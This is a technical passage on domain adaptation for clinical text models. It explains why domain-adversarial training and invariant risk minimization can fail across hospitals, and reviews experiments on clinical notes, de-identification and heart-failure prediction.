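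Even the measurable part of the bound is too loose to certify a model. The full theorem adds a term for sampling error in the estimate of D. For a linear classifier on 1,000 word counts, with 10,000 notes from each hospital and 95% confidence, this term is about 5.6, even though an error rate can't exceed 1. Getting the term below 0.05 would take about 260 million notes from each hospital. The inequality is more useful for identifying which quantities matter.

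Adversarial training aims to lower D and the error at Hospital A, but it doesn't control λ*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep learning theory, treats a high λ* as a failure to find a shared rule, which is a different problem from poorly aligned encodings.

### How removing features can raise the joint error

Once training has fixed an encoder, the available models are the task heads that use its output, which are a subset of the models that could have used the whole note. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, point out that moving from notes to encodings can therefore lower D but not raise it, and can raise λ* but not lower it. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, add that the increase in λ* can be arbitrarily large.

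*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes et al., 2019) gives an extreme case in which each note is a single number x, and the values of x are spread evenly over a range.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Range of x | −1 to 0 | 1 to 2 |
| True cases | x above −0.5 | x below 1.5 |
| What the encoder does | Adds 1 | Subtracts 1 |
| Range of the encoding | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
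| True cases after encoding | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 |

Before encoding, a model that flags every note with a value between −0.5 and 1.5 is correct on all notes at both hospitals, so λ*, the lowest combined error a single model can achieve, is 0. After encoding, a site head can't identify the hospital better than chance, but each encoded value has opposite labels at the two hospitals. The error rates at the two hospitals therefore sum to 1 for any model that uses the encoded values. A model with zero error at Hospital A would be wrong on every note at Hospital B, and its developer couldn't detect this from the training losses.

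An example from Johansson and colleagues may seem less contrived than an encoder that shifts one hospital up and the other down, because it needs only a choice between two features. It translates easily into notes. Suppose that at each hospital, half the notes record a fall and half contain a completed fall-risk screen. Every note that records a fall describes a person on the floor. Nurses at Hospital A complete the screen only for patients who haven't fallen, since the others already count as high risk, while nurses at Hospital B complete it only after a fall.

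An encoder that keeps only the description makes the model right everywhere. One that keeps only the screen makes it right every time at Hospital A, where the screen is missing exactly when there was a fall, and wrong every time at Hospital B, where the reverse holds. The screen appears in half the notes at both hospitals, so the site head can't use it to tell them apart. Both encoders therefore reach the best possible value of the training objective. Although the first is a good invariant encoding, no amount of unlabelled text from Hospital B can show the developer which of the two they have.

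Less severe losses occur when an encoder merges phrases that carry different information. Suppose "fell" records a real fall 90% of the time and "found on floor" 30% of the time, at both hospitals. Hospital A's staff mostly write "fell" and Hospital B's mostly write "found on floor", so the choice of phrase helps identify the hospital, and adversarial training pushes the encoder to represent both phrases the same way. If the mix is 80/20 at Hospital A and 20/80 at Hospital B, the merged encoding implies a fall with probability 0.78 at Hospital A (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) and 0.42 at Hospital B. Merging therefore creates a difference between the hospitals that the separate phrases did not have. Johansson and colleagues include a term for this loss in their own bound and label it unobservable.

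### Notes that the first hospital never had

Hospital B may also have kinds of notes that never occur at Hospital A, such as notes about children. Two labelling rules could then agree on every note at Hospital A but give opposite answers for the children, and both would fit the available data equally well. Aligning the encodings makes the children's notes resemble some group of adults' notes, but it can't ensure that the resemblance is clinically right.

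Reweighting is enough if every kind of note at Hospital B also occurs reasonably often at Hospital A, and the same text implies the same probability of a fall at both hospitals. A kind of note that makes up 1% of Hospital A's text and 10% of Hospital B's gets a weight of 10. The two distributions don't need to be equal, so forcing them to be can do harm for no benefit.

Johansson and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. The labelled set had all ten digits, and they removed more and more digits from a second, unlabelled set. A network trained only on the labelled set should cope well here, because it has already learned every remaining digit. The domain-adversarial network got steadily worse as the mix of digits in the two sets diverged. When they kept its encoder and refitted only the final classifier with labels for the second set, it did almost as well as a network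 trained fully on those labels. The encodings had kept most of the information, but the network needed those labels to use it properly.

Domain-adversarial training can still work where none of these guarantees apply. On a benchmark that places digits over random photographs, Johansson and colleagues cite earlier results of over 55% accuracy for plain training, over 80% for domain-adversarial training with unlabelled target images, and over 95% for training with labelled ones. The labelled source set contains no digits on photographs, so the overlap condition fails completely, yet the method recovers a good part of the lost accuracy. But each digit was equally common in both sets, and hospitals can't assume the same of diagnoses.

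### What unequal prevalence costs

Suppose the encodings have exactly the same distribution at both hospitals. The task head receives nothing else, so it flags the same share of notes, q, at each. At a hospital with prevalence π, the difference q − π equals false alarms minus missed cases, as shares of all notes. The error rate is false alarms *plus* missed cases, so it must be at least as large as the gap between q and π. Adding the two hospitals together:

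error at A + error at B ≥ |π_A − q| + |q − π_B| ≥ |π_A − π_B|

Ding and colleagues used two sources of notes on drug abuse, with prevalences of 41.1% and 19.8%. If the encoding were perfectly invariant, the error rates on the two sources would sum to at least 21.3 percentage points, regardless of the architecture or the amount of data.

For the fall detector, with prevalences of 10% at Hospital A and 2% at Hospital B, the minimum combined error across the two hospitals is 8 percentage points. The effect on patients depends on which hospital the errors occur at. A model with no errors at Hospital A flags 10% of notes at both hospitals. Among 10,000 notes at Hospital B, that is 1,000 flags for 200 real falls, so PPV can't exceed 0.20. A model with no errors at Hospital B flags 2% of notes at both hospitals, so among 10,000 notes at Hospital A it misses at least 800 of the 1,000 falls.

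Training rarely aligns encodings perfectly, and the argument weakens gradually as alignment gets worse. If the best possible site classifier errs on 45% of a balanced sample, the flag rates at the two hospitals can differ by at most 1 − 2 × 0.45, or 10 points. The drug-abuse errors would then sum to at least 11.3 points.

Zhao and colleagues proved a more general lower bound:

error at A + error at B ≥ ½ (J_labels − J_encodings)²

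J is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The bound holds when the labels differ at least as much as the encodings do. For 41.1% and 19.8% with perfect alignment, it gives only about 2 points, a tenth of what the simple argument gives. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't the tightest possible, since it gives 0 for their own counterexample, where the errors sum to 1. (The simple argument also gives 0 there, because half the notes are true cases at both hospitals.)

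They also tested for the effect on three sets of digit images with different class frequencies. With domain-adversarial training, accuracy on the unlabelled set rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the labelled set kept improving. A developer with no labels from Hospital B could easily train well past the peak.

The same arithmetic applies to groups of patients. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) shows that if a model gives positive predictions at the same rate in two demographic groups with different base rates, its error rate in at least one group is at least half the difference between those base rates. An encoder that hides a patient's group as well as the hospital can therefore have two sources of added error.

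### The limits of invariant risk minimization

IRM doesn't equalise the distribution of encodings, so the prevalence argument doesn't apply to it. But IRM requires an encoding to imply the same probability of a fall at every hospital, and label shift breaks this requirement. In the earlier example, the probability changed from 0.50 to 0.16. Under label shift, only an encoding that determined with certainty whether each patient would fall could meet the requirement.

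*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) assumes that prevalence is fixed across hospitals and that the developer has unlimited data from each training hospital. Each note has stable features, which relate to the label in the same way everywhere, and hospital-specific features, which don't. If the notes mix these features linearly, IRM finds the right model only when there are more training hospitals than hospital-specific features, so fifty such features would require at least 51 hospitals.

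For example, suppose one template phrase has an association of strength 2 with falls at Hospital A and 1 at Hospital B, while another has strength 1 at Hospital A and 2 at Hospital B. Each phrase alone is unstable, but their sum has a strength of 3 at both hospitals. If the two phrases are equally noisy, the same task head is optimal for the sum at both hospitals, so the sum satisfies IRM's condition. At a third hospital, where the strengths are −2 and −1, the sum has a strength of −3, and the head's predictions from it are reversed. With too few hospitals, there is always some combination like this, and using it gives a lower training error than using the stable features alone.

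In the non-linear case, training on more hospitals doesn't help unless they roughly cover the range of hospitals where the model might be used. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses only stable features on notes that resemble the training data, and all features on notes that don't. Its IRM penalty is almost zero because unfamiliar notes hardly ever occur in training. At a sufficiently different hospital, nearly all notes are unfamiliar, and the model behaves like one trained in the ordinary way. If the hospital-specific correlations reverse there, its accuracy can drop almost to zero. This proves that a bad model can look excellent to the developer, but not that training will produce one.

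Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that IRMv1, the practical shortcut for IRM, can miss the intended invariance and generalize worse than ordinary training, even in simple cases close to the ones that motivated IRM. They also found that it is very sensitive to the particular sample. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, report that ordinary training on source data often beats methods based on causal invariance on realistic benchmarks, both because the stable features usually can't be identified from the training sites and because those features alone may predict poorly.

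These results don't rule out that looking for stable features could help. *Rural Readiness* (2026) describes later work by Rosenfeld and others as showing, for specific formal settings, that invariance methods can't fundamentally improve on pooled training. Hospitals may not fit those settings.

### What conditional alignment can recover

The best way to address the prevalence result is to match P(h | Y) instead of P(h), as C-DANN tries to do. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) calls the required condition generalized label shift. It holds when encodings of falls have the same distribution at both hospitals and so do encodings of non-falls, even if the notes themselves look completely different.

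If the condition holds, any task head on those encodings has the same sensitivity and specificity at both hospitals, which is close to what a hospital wants from a transferred safety claim. The model's overall error rates at the two hospitals also sum to at most twice its miss rate or false-positive rate at Hospital A, whichever is higher. For a fall detector that misses 20% of falls and wrongly flags 2% of other notes, the limit is 0.40. If falls appear in 10% of notes at one hospital and 2% at the other, the actual sum is about 0.06, so the limit holds but is loose.

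Aligning within labels seems to require labels from Hospital B. Tachet des Combes and colleagues avoid this by estimating how common each label is there and reweighting Hospital A's notes to match. They adapt the estimate from Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. With two labels it comes down to:

prevalence at B = (share flagged at B − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

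The false alarm rate (0.02) and sensitivity (0.80) come from Hospital A. If the detector flags 356 of 10,000 notes at Hospital B, the estimated prevalence there is (0.0356 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.02, which is correct. An engineer can then adjust the predicted probabilities for the lower prevalence. The formula works even for a poor model, provided it flags cases and non-cases at different rates.

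Now suppose a template heading at Hospital B raises the false alarm rate from 2% to 5%. The detector flags 650 notes, and the formula gives a prevalence of 5.8%, nearly three times the true figure. The hospital can't tell from the flag count alone whether falls or false alarms have increased. Lipton and colleagues also provide a statistical test for label shift, but a changed template can trigger it just as a real change in prevalence would.

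The same gap remains after reweighting the encodings. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that matching the reweighted encodings is enough if falls and non-falls occupy separate regions that are the same at both hospitals. Checking this condition requires labels from Hospital B. In Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, prevalence is already equal at the two hospitals, so reweighting changes nothing and the model is still wrong on every note at Hospital B. Reweighted versions of three adaptation methods, including domain-adversarial training, still outperformed the originals, by a wide margin when label frequencies differed greatly.

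Other ways around these limits also work only under certain conditions. Wu and colleagues relax the alignment so that encodings don't have to match exactly, and state the assumptions this requires. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) finds that each family of invariance methods succeeds under some kinds of shift and fails under others. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) proves that a developer can recover the new site's conditional distributions without its labels if there are enough training sites and a small number of changing parameters account for the differences between sites. A hospital can't tell from unlabelled notes which of these conditions it meets.

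A few labels from the new site can replace many assumptions. Kostin and colleagues study how to use a small labelled sample to choose among candidate models, each built on a different guess about which features are stable. In their linear setting, the sample needed grows as 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap in error between the best candidate and the others, while ordinary cross-validation may need a sample that grows as 1/Δ². When the candidates differ by very little, no method can reliably pick the best one. This suits a hospital fairly well, because the dangerous differences between candidates are the large ones, which need the fewest labels to detect.

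### Why a limit on average error is not a safety guarantee

Even if λ* were known and small, and the bound on error at Hospital B were only one percentage point above the error at Hospital A, the detector could still miss many more falls at Hospital B. At 2% prevalence, 200 of 10,000 notes record a fall, and one percentage point of extra error is 100 notes. If all 100 are missed cases, the detector catches 60 falls instead of 160, and its sensitivity drops from 80% to 30%. In general, extra error made up entirely of missed cases lowers sensitivity by that error divided by the prevalence. If the 100 errors are all false alarms, sensitivity doesn't change and PPV falls from 0.45 to 0.35.

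Average error can rank a worse model above a better one. At Hospital B, the detector misses 40 falls and raises 196 false alarms, for an error rate of 2.36%. A program that never flags anything would miss every fall but have a lower error rate, 2%.

A developer could weight missed cases more heavily than false alarms. Ben-David and colleagues note that other losses lead to other forms of the bound, but each form's version of λ* would still depend on labels from Hospital B.

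The bound doesn't account for calibration. Ben-David and colleagues define a model as a function that outputs 0 or 1, so two models that make the same decisions have the same error, even if one gives a borderline note a probability of 0.51 and the other gives it 0.99.

The overall error rate can also hide gaps between patient groups. Suppose 500 of Hospital B's 10,000 notes concern patients who speak little English, and ten of those 500 record a fall. Missing all ten falls adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the overall error. Aligning the encodings within each label wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because it matches the encodings of all 200 falls as a group, and the other 190 can offset large differences in these ten.

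## Controlled experiments on clinical text

A researcher with labelled notes from two hospitals can test how removing source-specific features affects a model's errors on notes from elsewhere, while a hospital with only unlabelled notes has to assume the effect. The researcher can train one model with a removal method and another without it, then count both models' errors. For a safety claim, the most useful measure is usually sensitivity (also called recall) at a hospital that supplied no training notes. Most experiments on clinical text don't measure this for domain-adversarial training, either because both hospitals supplied training notes or because the experiment tested a different method.

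### Changing the prevalence at two known hospitals

Ding and colleagues tested backdoor adjustment, which gives the classifier each note's source as an input, on their 4,405 social history sections labelled for drug abuse. The sections came from the University of Washington (UW) and from MIMIC-III, which holds intensive care records from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Two sources have only one difference in prevalence between them, so the researchers created many more by resampling.

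Each run used 2,000 sections for training and 500 for testing. In the training set, 50% of UW sections and 20% of MIMIC sections were positive. The test sets had other prevalences, but the overall prevalence and each source's share of the notes stayed the same as in training. If each source supplies half the notes, for example, the design allows these sets:

| | UW sections positive | MIMIC sections positive | All sections positive |
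|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| Test, prevalences swapped | 20% | 50% | 35% |
| Test, gap widened | 65% | 5% | 35% |

A model that treats UW's writing style as a sign of drug abuse will do badly when the sources' prevalences swap and well when the gap between them widens, even though the number of cases is the same in both situations. Ding and colleagues tried 1,287 combinations of source mix and prevalence, with five random draws of each.

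They first represented each section by which words appear in it. With these features, the adjusted model's PR AUC stayed between 0.90 and 0.94, while an ordinary logistic regression ranged from 0.87 to 0.95. The adjusted model scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher when a larger share of the positive sections came from MIMIC than in training. The ordinary model scored 0.01 to 0.02 higher when a larger share came from UW. This is expected because UW's writing style was then an even better clue than in training, and the adjusted model relies less on it. A hospital rarely knows which way its prevalence will move, so the narrower range seems worth the small loss.

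The researchers also tried Sentence-BERT, a small neural network that turns each section into 384 numbers. It gave the best results when the test set resembled the training set, but its performance dropped more as the two diverged. With an even mix of sources, the adjusted model's scores on these encodings ranged from 0.87 to 0.93. At the largest shifts towards MIMIC, the adjusted model still scored 0.04 to 0.06 higher than the unadjusted one.

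Every run trained on notes from both sources, so the experiment doesn't test the model at a new hospital, where the wording of notes would differ. It supports a claim that a model built for UW and Beth Israel Deaconess will keep ranking notes well at those two hospitals if the prevalences there change. The UW notes came from chronic pain patients and the MIMIC notes were intensive care discharge notes, so the two sources differ in patients and note types as well as hospital. PR AUC doesn't show how many cases the model would miss at a hospital's chosen threshold.

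### Encodings from larger language models

A language model trained on a great deal of text might depend less on one hospital's quirks. In *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) tested this with the openly available Llama 2 models (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters). They averaged each model's final-layer output over each section and fitted a logistic regression to these averages, using 800 sections for training and 200 for testing.

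To measure stability, they plotted PR AUC against the logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' prevalences and fitted a straight line. A slope of zero means that performance stays the same however the prevalences move. These are the slopes when 48% of all sections were positive:

| Representation of the text | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | −0.024 | −0.001 |
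| Sentence-BERT | −0.044 | −0.012 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | −0.024 | 0.001 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | −0.022 | 0.003 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | −0.027 | −0.003 |

Without adjustment, Llama 2 was about as sensitive to the shift as a model using single words as features, and the largest version was no less sensitive than the smallest. Backdoor adjustment nearly eliminated this sensitivity for every model on the drug-abuse notes. In a parallel test on hate speech from two online sources, it reduced Llama 2's sensitivity, measured by slope, by only about 40% to 60%, so the stronger result on the drug-abuse notes may be partly because that task was easy.

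A model can have a flat line and still perform poorly. Single words usually gave the flattest lines after adjustment, but their PR AUC was typically lower than that of the neural encodings. Random guessing would have a slope of zero here, because the overall prevalence never changes. A claim that a model is stable across hospitals should therefore include its level of performance.

Llama 2 is several generations old. The study also used it only as a fixed encoder, so the results don't cover a model that a hospital fine-tunes or prompts directly.

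### Rewriting notes and testing them elsewhere

Feder and colleagues came closer to testing models at a new hospital. They trained models on MIMIC-III, with and without CATO's imitations of other caregivers' styles, and tested them on datasets from other sources.

In the main clinical task, a BERT model pretrained on biomedical abstracts was trained on MIMIC notes and tested on finding medical conditions in notes from i2b2-2010, a public collection assembled for a research competition. Annotators labelled both sets under the same guidelines, which removes one common reason for a drop in performance. Averaged over five runs, CATO raised PPV by more than 7 percentage points and sensitivity by more than 8 compared with ordinary training. Reweighting, an MMD penalty, IRM and GroupDRO (which trains for the worst-performing group instead of the average) also helped, but less.

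Domain-adversarial training was not among the baselines. The MMD penalty is its closest relative in the comparison.

On held-out MIMIC notes, the only method that beat ordinary training was naive augmentation, in which an LLM writes more examples. On the i2b2-2010 notes, naive augmentation did worse than all the methods designed for distribution shift. A developer who could test only at the original hospital would therefore have picked the wrong method for the i2b2-2010 notes.

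The i2b2-2010 test is not fully independent of CATO's training data, because some of the public i2b2-2010 notes come from the same hospital. The appendix to the CATO paper lists the sources of i2b2-2010 as Partners HealthCare in Boston, the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and the Department of Veterans Affairs. But *Pooling annotated corpora for clinical concept extraction* and *Combining Contextualized Embeddings and Prior Knowledge for Clinical Named Entity Recognition* both replace Veterans Affairs with Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital that MIMIC comes from. According to *Integrating shortest dependency path and sentence sequence into a deep learning framework*, the organisers later withdrew Pittsburgh's notes, leaving 426 discharge summaries from two hospitals. *Semantic Modeling for Exposomics with Exploratory Evaluation in Clinical Context* used 73 summaries from Beth Israel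 Deaconess out of this collection, so at least one in six of the public notes comes from that hospital.

The gains may well be real. A method that makes a model less dependent on individual writing styles could help within Beth Israel Deaconess as well as outside it. But a gain averaged over both hospitals doesn't show that the method helps at a new one. Anyone with the data could test this by scoring the Partners notes separately.

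A smaller experiment in the same paper doesn't have this problem. The task was to find details that could still identify a patient after software had removed names, dates and other standard identifiers. The models were trained on MIMIC notes and tested on discharge summaries from Partners.

| Training method | PPV | Sensitivity | Details missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.3% | 90.1% | 99 |
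| Reweighting | 56.8% | 91.4% | 86 |
| Reweighting and MMD penalty | 56.2% | 91.5% | 85 |
| CATO | 59.8% | 90.2% | 98 |

CATO has the best F1 score, 71.9% compared with 70.0% for reweighting, but nearly all of its improvement is in PPV, meaning it deletes harmless text less often. For a hospital that wants to protect its patients' privacy, the important number is the count of missed details, which CATO leaves almost unchanged. Reweighting removes about one miss in eight and needs no rewriting. Adding the MMD penalty, the only part of this comparison that tries to make encodings invariant, changes very little.

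The move to Partners raised the ordinary model's sensitivity but lowered its PPV. On MIMIC notes, the model had a sensitivity of 78.1% and a PPV of 80.6%. At Partners, its sensitivity was 12 points higher and its PPV was 27 points lower.

Two other experiments support the idea behind CATO. In one, models divided notes into sections without seeing the headings, and CATO again did best on private notes from elsewhere. The other used restaurant reviews with a deliberately planted false clue. Ordinary training reached an accuracy of 0.85 on the original reviews but 0.64 on the altered set. CATO reached 0.75 on the altered set, recovering about half of the loss, while reweighting reached only 0.68.

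### Hiding common symptom words

Zhou and colleagues trained a model to find symptoms in notes from UW Medical Center and tested it on 200 notes from the Seattle Cancer Care Alliance, which supplied no labelled training notes. The test patients had prostate cancer or lymphoma. The researchers trained one version of the model on 1,028 outpatient and emergency notes written early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and another on 245 notes about patients later diagnosed with lung or ovarian cancer. They trained each version with and without masking common symptom words.

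Masking raised the sensitivity of the model trained on the COVID-era notes from 67.5% to 69.9% at the cancer centre. Adding further pretraining on unlabelled UW notes raised it to 72.6%, while PPV fell from 90.1% to 88.9%. With both techniques, the model found nearly 290 more of the 5,629 symptom mentions in the test notes and produced about 90 more false alarms, but it still missed more than 1,500 mentions.

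Masking did not help the model trained on the cancer notes. Used alone, it lowered PPV from 84.1% to 82.5% and left sensitivity about the same.

The difference seems to come from how the training notes used certain words. In the COVID-era notes, some symptom words often appeared where the annotators did not mark a symptom, so the model learned to ignore them. At the cancer centre, the same words more often described a real symptom. Masking the words during training weakened this tendency, and most of the words that the model missed less often after masking fit the pattern. The cancer notes had fewer such words, so masking had less to correct and mostly removed useful information.

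A developer can't see this pattern without labels from the new hospital, because it depends on what the words mean there. Zhou and colleagues also tried adding unlabelled notes from the cancer centre to the pretraining data, but this didn't help.

The choice of training notes affected missed symptoms more than masking or extra pretraining did. Without either technique, the model trained on cancer notes had a sensitivity of 74.8%, higher than the COVID-era model reached with both, despite learning from fewer than half as many labelled symptoms. Its PPV was about five points lower than the improved COVID-era model's, so which model is safer depends on how the hospital uses the output.

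### Missed identifiers

An identifier that de-identification software misses stays in the shared file, so sensitivity is the central safety property for this task. Lee, Dobbins and colleagues (2021), in *Transferability of Neural Network Clinical De-identification Systems*, measured sensitivity for transfer in both directions between Partners HealthCare and UW. They used NeuroNER, a neural network that predates large language models, and adjusted the label categories to match across the datasets.

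On UW notes, a system trained at UW found 91.8% of identifiers, while systems trained on three Partners collections found between 77.7% and 79.2%. The gap was larger on Partners notes, where a system trained at Partners found 86.3% and one trained at UW found 65.2%. A UW note contains about 45 identifiers on average, so the Partners systems would miss nine or ten per note, compared with fewer than four for the local system. Some of these misses are partial, because the strict scoring gave no credit to a system that marked only "Jane" in "Jane Doe", but a surname left in the file still leaks identifying information.

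Results varied very widely around this average by note type. Trained on Partners discharge summaries alone, the system found 96.7% of identifiers in UW surgery notes but 44.4% in UW psychiatry notes. Training on psychiatric records from Partners raised the psychiatry figure only to 56.6%, slightly less than the 58.3% from training on a mixed collection. Psychiatry was one of ten note types in the UW data but contained 1,233 of the 3,094 patient names. Failures in psychiatry notes, where transfer worked worst, would therefore be among those that expose the most people and arguably do the most harm.

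Lee and colleagues also tested two techniques for domain generalization. Common-specific decomposition splits the network's last layer into a part shared by all the training collections and a part specific to each, then discards the specific part before use. Joint domain learning adds a second output that predicts which collection a sentence came from. It resembles domain-adversarial training without the gradient reversal, so it encourages the network to keep information about the source. For each test, the researchers trained on two Partners collections and measured performance on the third.

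| Collection left out of training | Sensitivity, plain system | Sensitivity, common-specific decomposition | Sensitivity, joint domain learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 81.5% | 78.6% | 81.7% |
| Mixed notes | 77.1% | 69.2% | 71.8% |
| Psychiatric intake records | 80.8% | 65.5% | 68.8% |

Discarding the source-specific part made the system miss more identifiers in every case, and nearly twice as many in the psychiatric records. Joint domain learning also did worse than the plain system on two of the three collections, but it always did better than the decomposition. This is weak evidence about hospitals, because all three collections come from one health system and differ mainly in note type. Training also used only two collections, whereas Lee and colleagues point out that common-specific decomposition had earlier achieved its best results with 25 to 76 domains. Still,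 a developer with notes from two or three hospitals would have about as few domains to train on.

Local labels worked better. When the researchers continued training the Partners system on UW notes, its sensitivity at UW reached 92.3%, slightly higher than that of the system trained only at UW. They estimate that 50 to 150 labelled local notes, depending on the note type, are enough to reach an F1 score of 90% with this approach, compared with about 300 when training from scratch. Social work notes were an exception and passed 80% only with all 800 UW training notes.

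Compared with training at UW alone, the combined approach raised sensitivity for record numbers and similar codes from 53.3% to 93.2%, but lowered it for patient names from 87.1% to 83.4% and for phone numbers from 90.6% to 85.2%. The test set had only 200 notes, so the smaller changes may be partly noise. But a hospital that looked only at the overall score would have seen an improvement and might have released more patient names.

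### Domain-adversarial training on clinical text

*Aspect-augmented Adversarial Networks for Domain Adaptation* (2017) reports the strongest direct result for domain-adversarial training on clinical text. The model classified pathology reports for one type of breast disease using labels for another. It encodes each report differently depending on the disease being classified, then uses an adversary to align the two sets of encodings. Over six such transfers, adversarial training improved performance by 20.2 percentage points, and the full model came within 5.7 points of one trained on labels for the target disease.

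These gains are large enough to show that the technique can work on medical language. But the transfer was between questions about pathology reports, and moving between hospitals changes other things, including templates, abbreviations, patients and labelling habits. The result is also reported as accuracy, which doesn't show how many cancers the model would miss.

*Adapting Event Extractors to Medical Data* (2020) applied adversarial training to software that finds mentions of events in text. It compared this method with domain-adaptive fine-tuning, in which a language model first trains on unlabelled text from the new domain and then learns the task. Adversarial training does both at once, so aligning the encodings of the two domains can interfere with learning the task. The paper tested transfer into medical text, which is a different problem from transfer between two hospitals' notes.

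Negation would be a good place to test the method properly, because the errors matter and are easy to count. A model that overlooks "denies" can record a fall that never happened. *Improving negation detection with negation-focused pre-training* (2022) cites earlier evidence that negation detectors transfer poorly because different kinds of text express negation differently. It addresses this without an adversary, using extra pretraining that hides negation words and makes the model predict them.

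None of these three works used an adversary to transfer a model from one hospital's notes to another's, and neither did Ding's, Feder's, Zhou's or Lee's groups. To test this, a team could train a model with a site head on labelled notes from several hospitals, fix the threshold, and count missed cases and false alarms at a hospital it had left out. It would then compare these counts with those of a model without the site head. Lee's results with few training collections are a reason to include as many hospitals as possible.

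### What an adversary leaves behind

Encodings can still contain site information after domain-adversarial training, even when the site head does no better than chance. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed this problem for demographic traits in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained text classifiers on social media posts, with an adversary trained to recover traits of the writer, such as race or gender, from the encodings. By the end of training, the adversary's accuracy was at chance, but a new classifier trained on encodings from the frozen encoder recovered the traits well above chance. They found the same result across several tasks, traits and datasets, and warned against relying on adversarial training to remove sensitive information.

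This can happen because the encoder keeps changing while the adversary trains. Suppose the site head has learned that a high value of some number in the encoding means Hospital B. The encoder can then reverse the meaning of that number, which makes the site head wrong without removing any information about the hospital.

Elazar and Goldberg studied posts rather than clinical notes, but hospital templates probably affect text more than an author's age or gender does. A developer who claims to have removed the hospital's signal should therefore freeze the encoder, train new classifiers to predict the hospital from its output, and test them on notes used to train neither the encoder nor the classifiers. At least one classifier should be non-linear. Each gives only a minimum estimate of the information that remains, since a better classifier might find more.

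The right target for this test is usually not 50%. If the encoding keeps the true label and prevalence differs between hospitals, the label itself gives some information about the source. With equal numbers of notes from each hospital, a classifier that knows only the label, and guesses the hospital with the higher prevalence whenever the label is positive, has this accuracy:

accuracy = ½ + ½ (π_A − π_B)

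Here π_A is the higher of the two prevalences. The result is 54% for falls, with prevalences of 10% and 2%, and about 61% for the drug-abuse notes, with prevalences of 41.1% and 19.8%. If a fresh classifier identified the source of the drug-abuse notes 61% of the time, that would not be evidence of a leftover template. If no classifier could beat 50%, the encoder would have discarded some of the information about drug abuse along with the hospital's style.

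A developer can separate the two by running the test once on cases and once on non-cases. The earlier limit on how far flag rates can differ then applies to each group. If the best possible classifier identifies the hospital for 55% of cases in a balanced sample, the model's sensitivity at the two hospitals can differ by at most 10 percentage points. If it identifies the hospital for 65% of non-cases, the false alarm rates can differ by up to 30 points. A fall detector with a false alarm rate of 2% at one hospital could then have a rate as high as 32% at the other.

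These are upper limits, and a model may not use all the information that its encoding contains. A developer can check whether the model uses a feature by editing notes, for example by pasting "FALL RISK SCREEN: completed" into a few hundred of Hospital A's notes and seeing whether the model's flags change. Like masking, this only covers features that somebody has thought to try.

Running the test on cases alone also requires someone at Hospital B to read notes and label the ones that record a fall. With those labels, the hospital can measure the model's sensitivity directly.

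## Experiments on coded records and medical images

Researchers have tested domain-adversarial training with named hospitals as the domains, but they used coded records and medical images rather than clinical notes. These experiments measure whether a site head improves a model's predictions for another hospital's patients, which the experiments on clinical text did not.

The results only partly apply to free text. Hospitals can translate their laboratory tests into shared codes before a model reads them, but nobody can do the same for the wording of a note. Much of what identifies the hospital in a tissue image comes from the stain and the scanner, which have little to do with the patient's disease. In a note, the same words can both identify the hospital and record the clinical finding, as when one hospital's staff write "fell" and another's write "found on floor". Removing what identifies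 the hospital is therefore more likely to remove clinical information from a note, so a method that works on codes or images will probably work less well on notes.

### Predicting heart failure at another hospital

*AdaDiag* (Zhang, Chen and Bui, 2022) reports the most favourable result between two hospitals. Its model uses a patient's earlier abnormal laboratory tests, listed in time order, to predict whether the patient will receive a first diagnosis of heart failure at the next visit. The records came from UCLA's health system and MIMIC-IV, a newer collection from Beth Israel Deaconess.

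| | UCLA | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 18,736 | 27,782 |
| Average visits per patient | 15.1 | 5.3 |
| Different laboratory codes | 1,218 | 272 |
| Patients who developed heart failure | 16.4% | 27.7% |

Both sets used the same coding system, but only 139 codes appeared in both.

The encoder, which has the same design as the language model BERT, first learned to fill in hidden codes in unlabelled sequences from both hospitals. It then learned to predict heart failure from one hospital's labels, while a site head compared sequences from both.

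This site head gives each sequence a score instead of a probability. It learns to widen the gap between the two hospitals' average scores, while the encoder learns to narrow it. The gap approximates the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to match another. When the hospitals' encodings are far apart, an ordinary site classifier's probabilities are all close to 0 or 1, so it passes almost no gradient to the encoder. The score gap still provides a usable gradient. Because the site head could also widen the gap just by using larger weights, the training procedure clips each of its weights to between −0.01 and 0.01 after every step.

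These are the results for models trained with labels from MIMIC-IV:

| Training | ROC AUC on MIMIC-IV | ROC AUC at UCLA | PR AUC at UCLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining, no adversary | 0.800 | 0.622 | 0.246 |
| Adversary only | 0.798 | 0.646 | 0.266 |
| Pretraining only | 0.800 | 0.682 | 0.283 |
| Pretraining and adversary | 0.799 | 0.709 | 0.294 |

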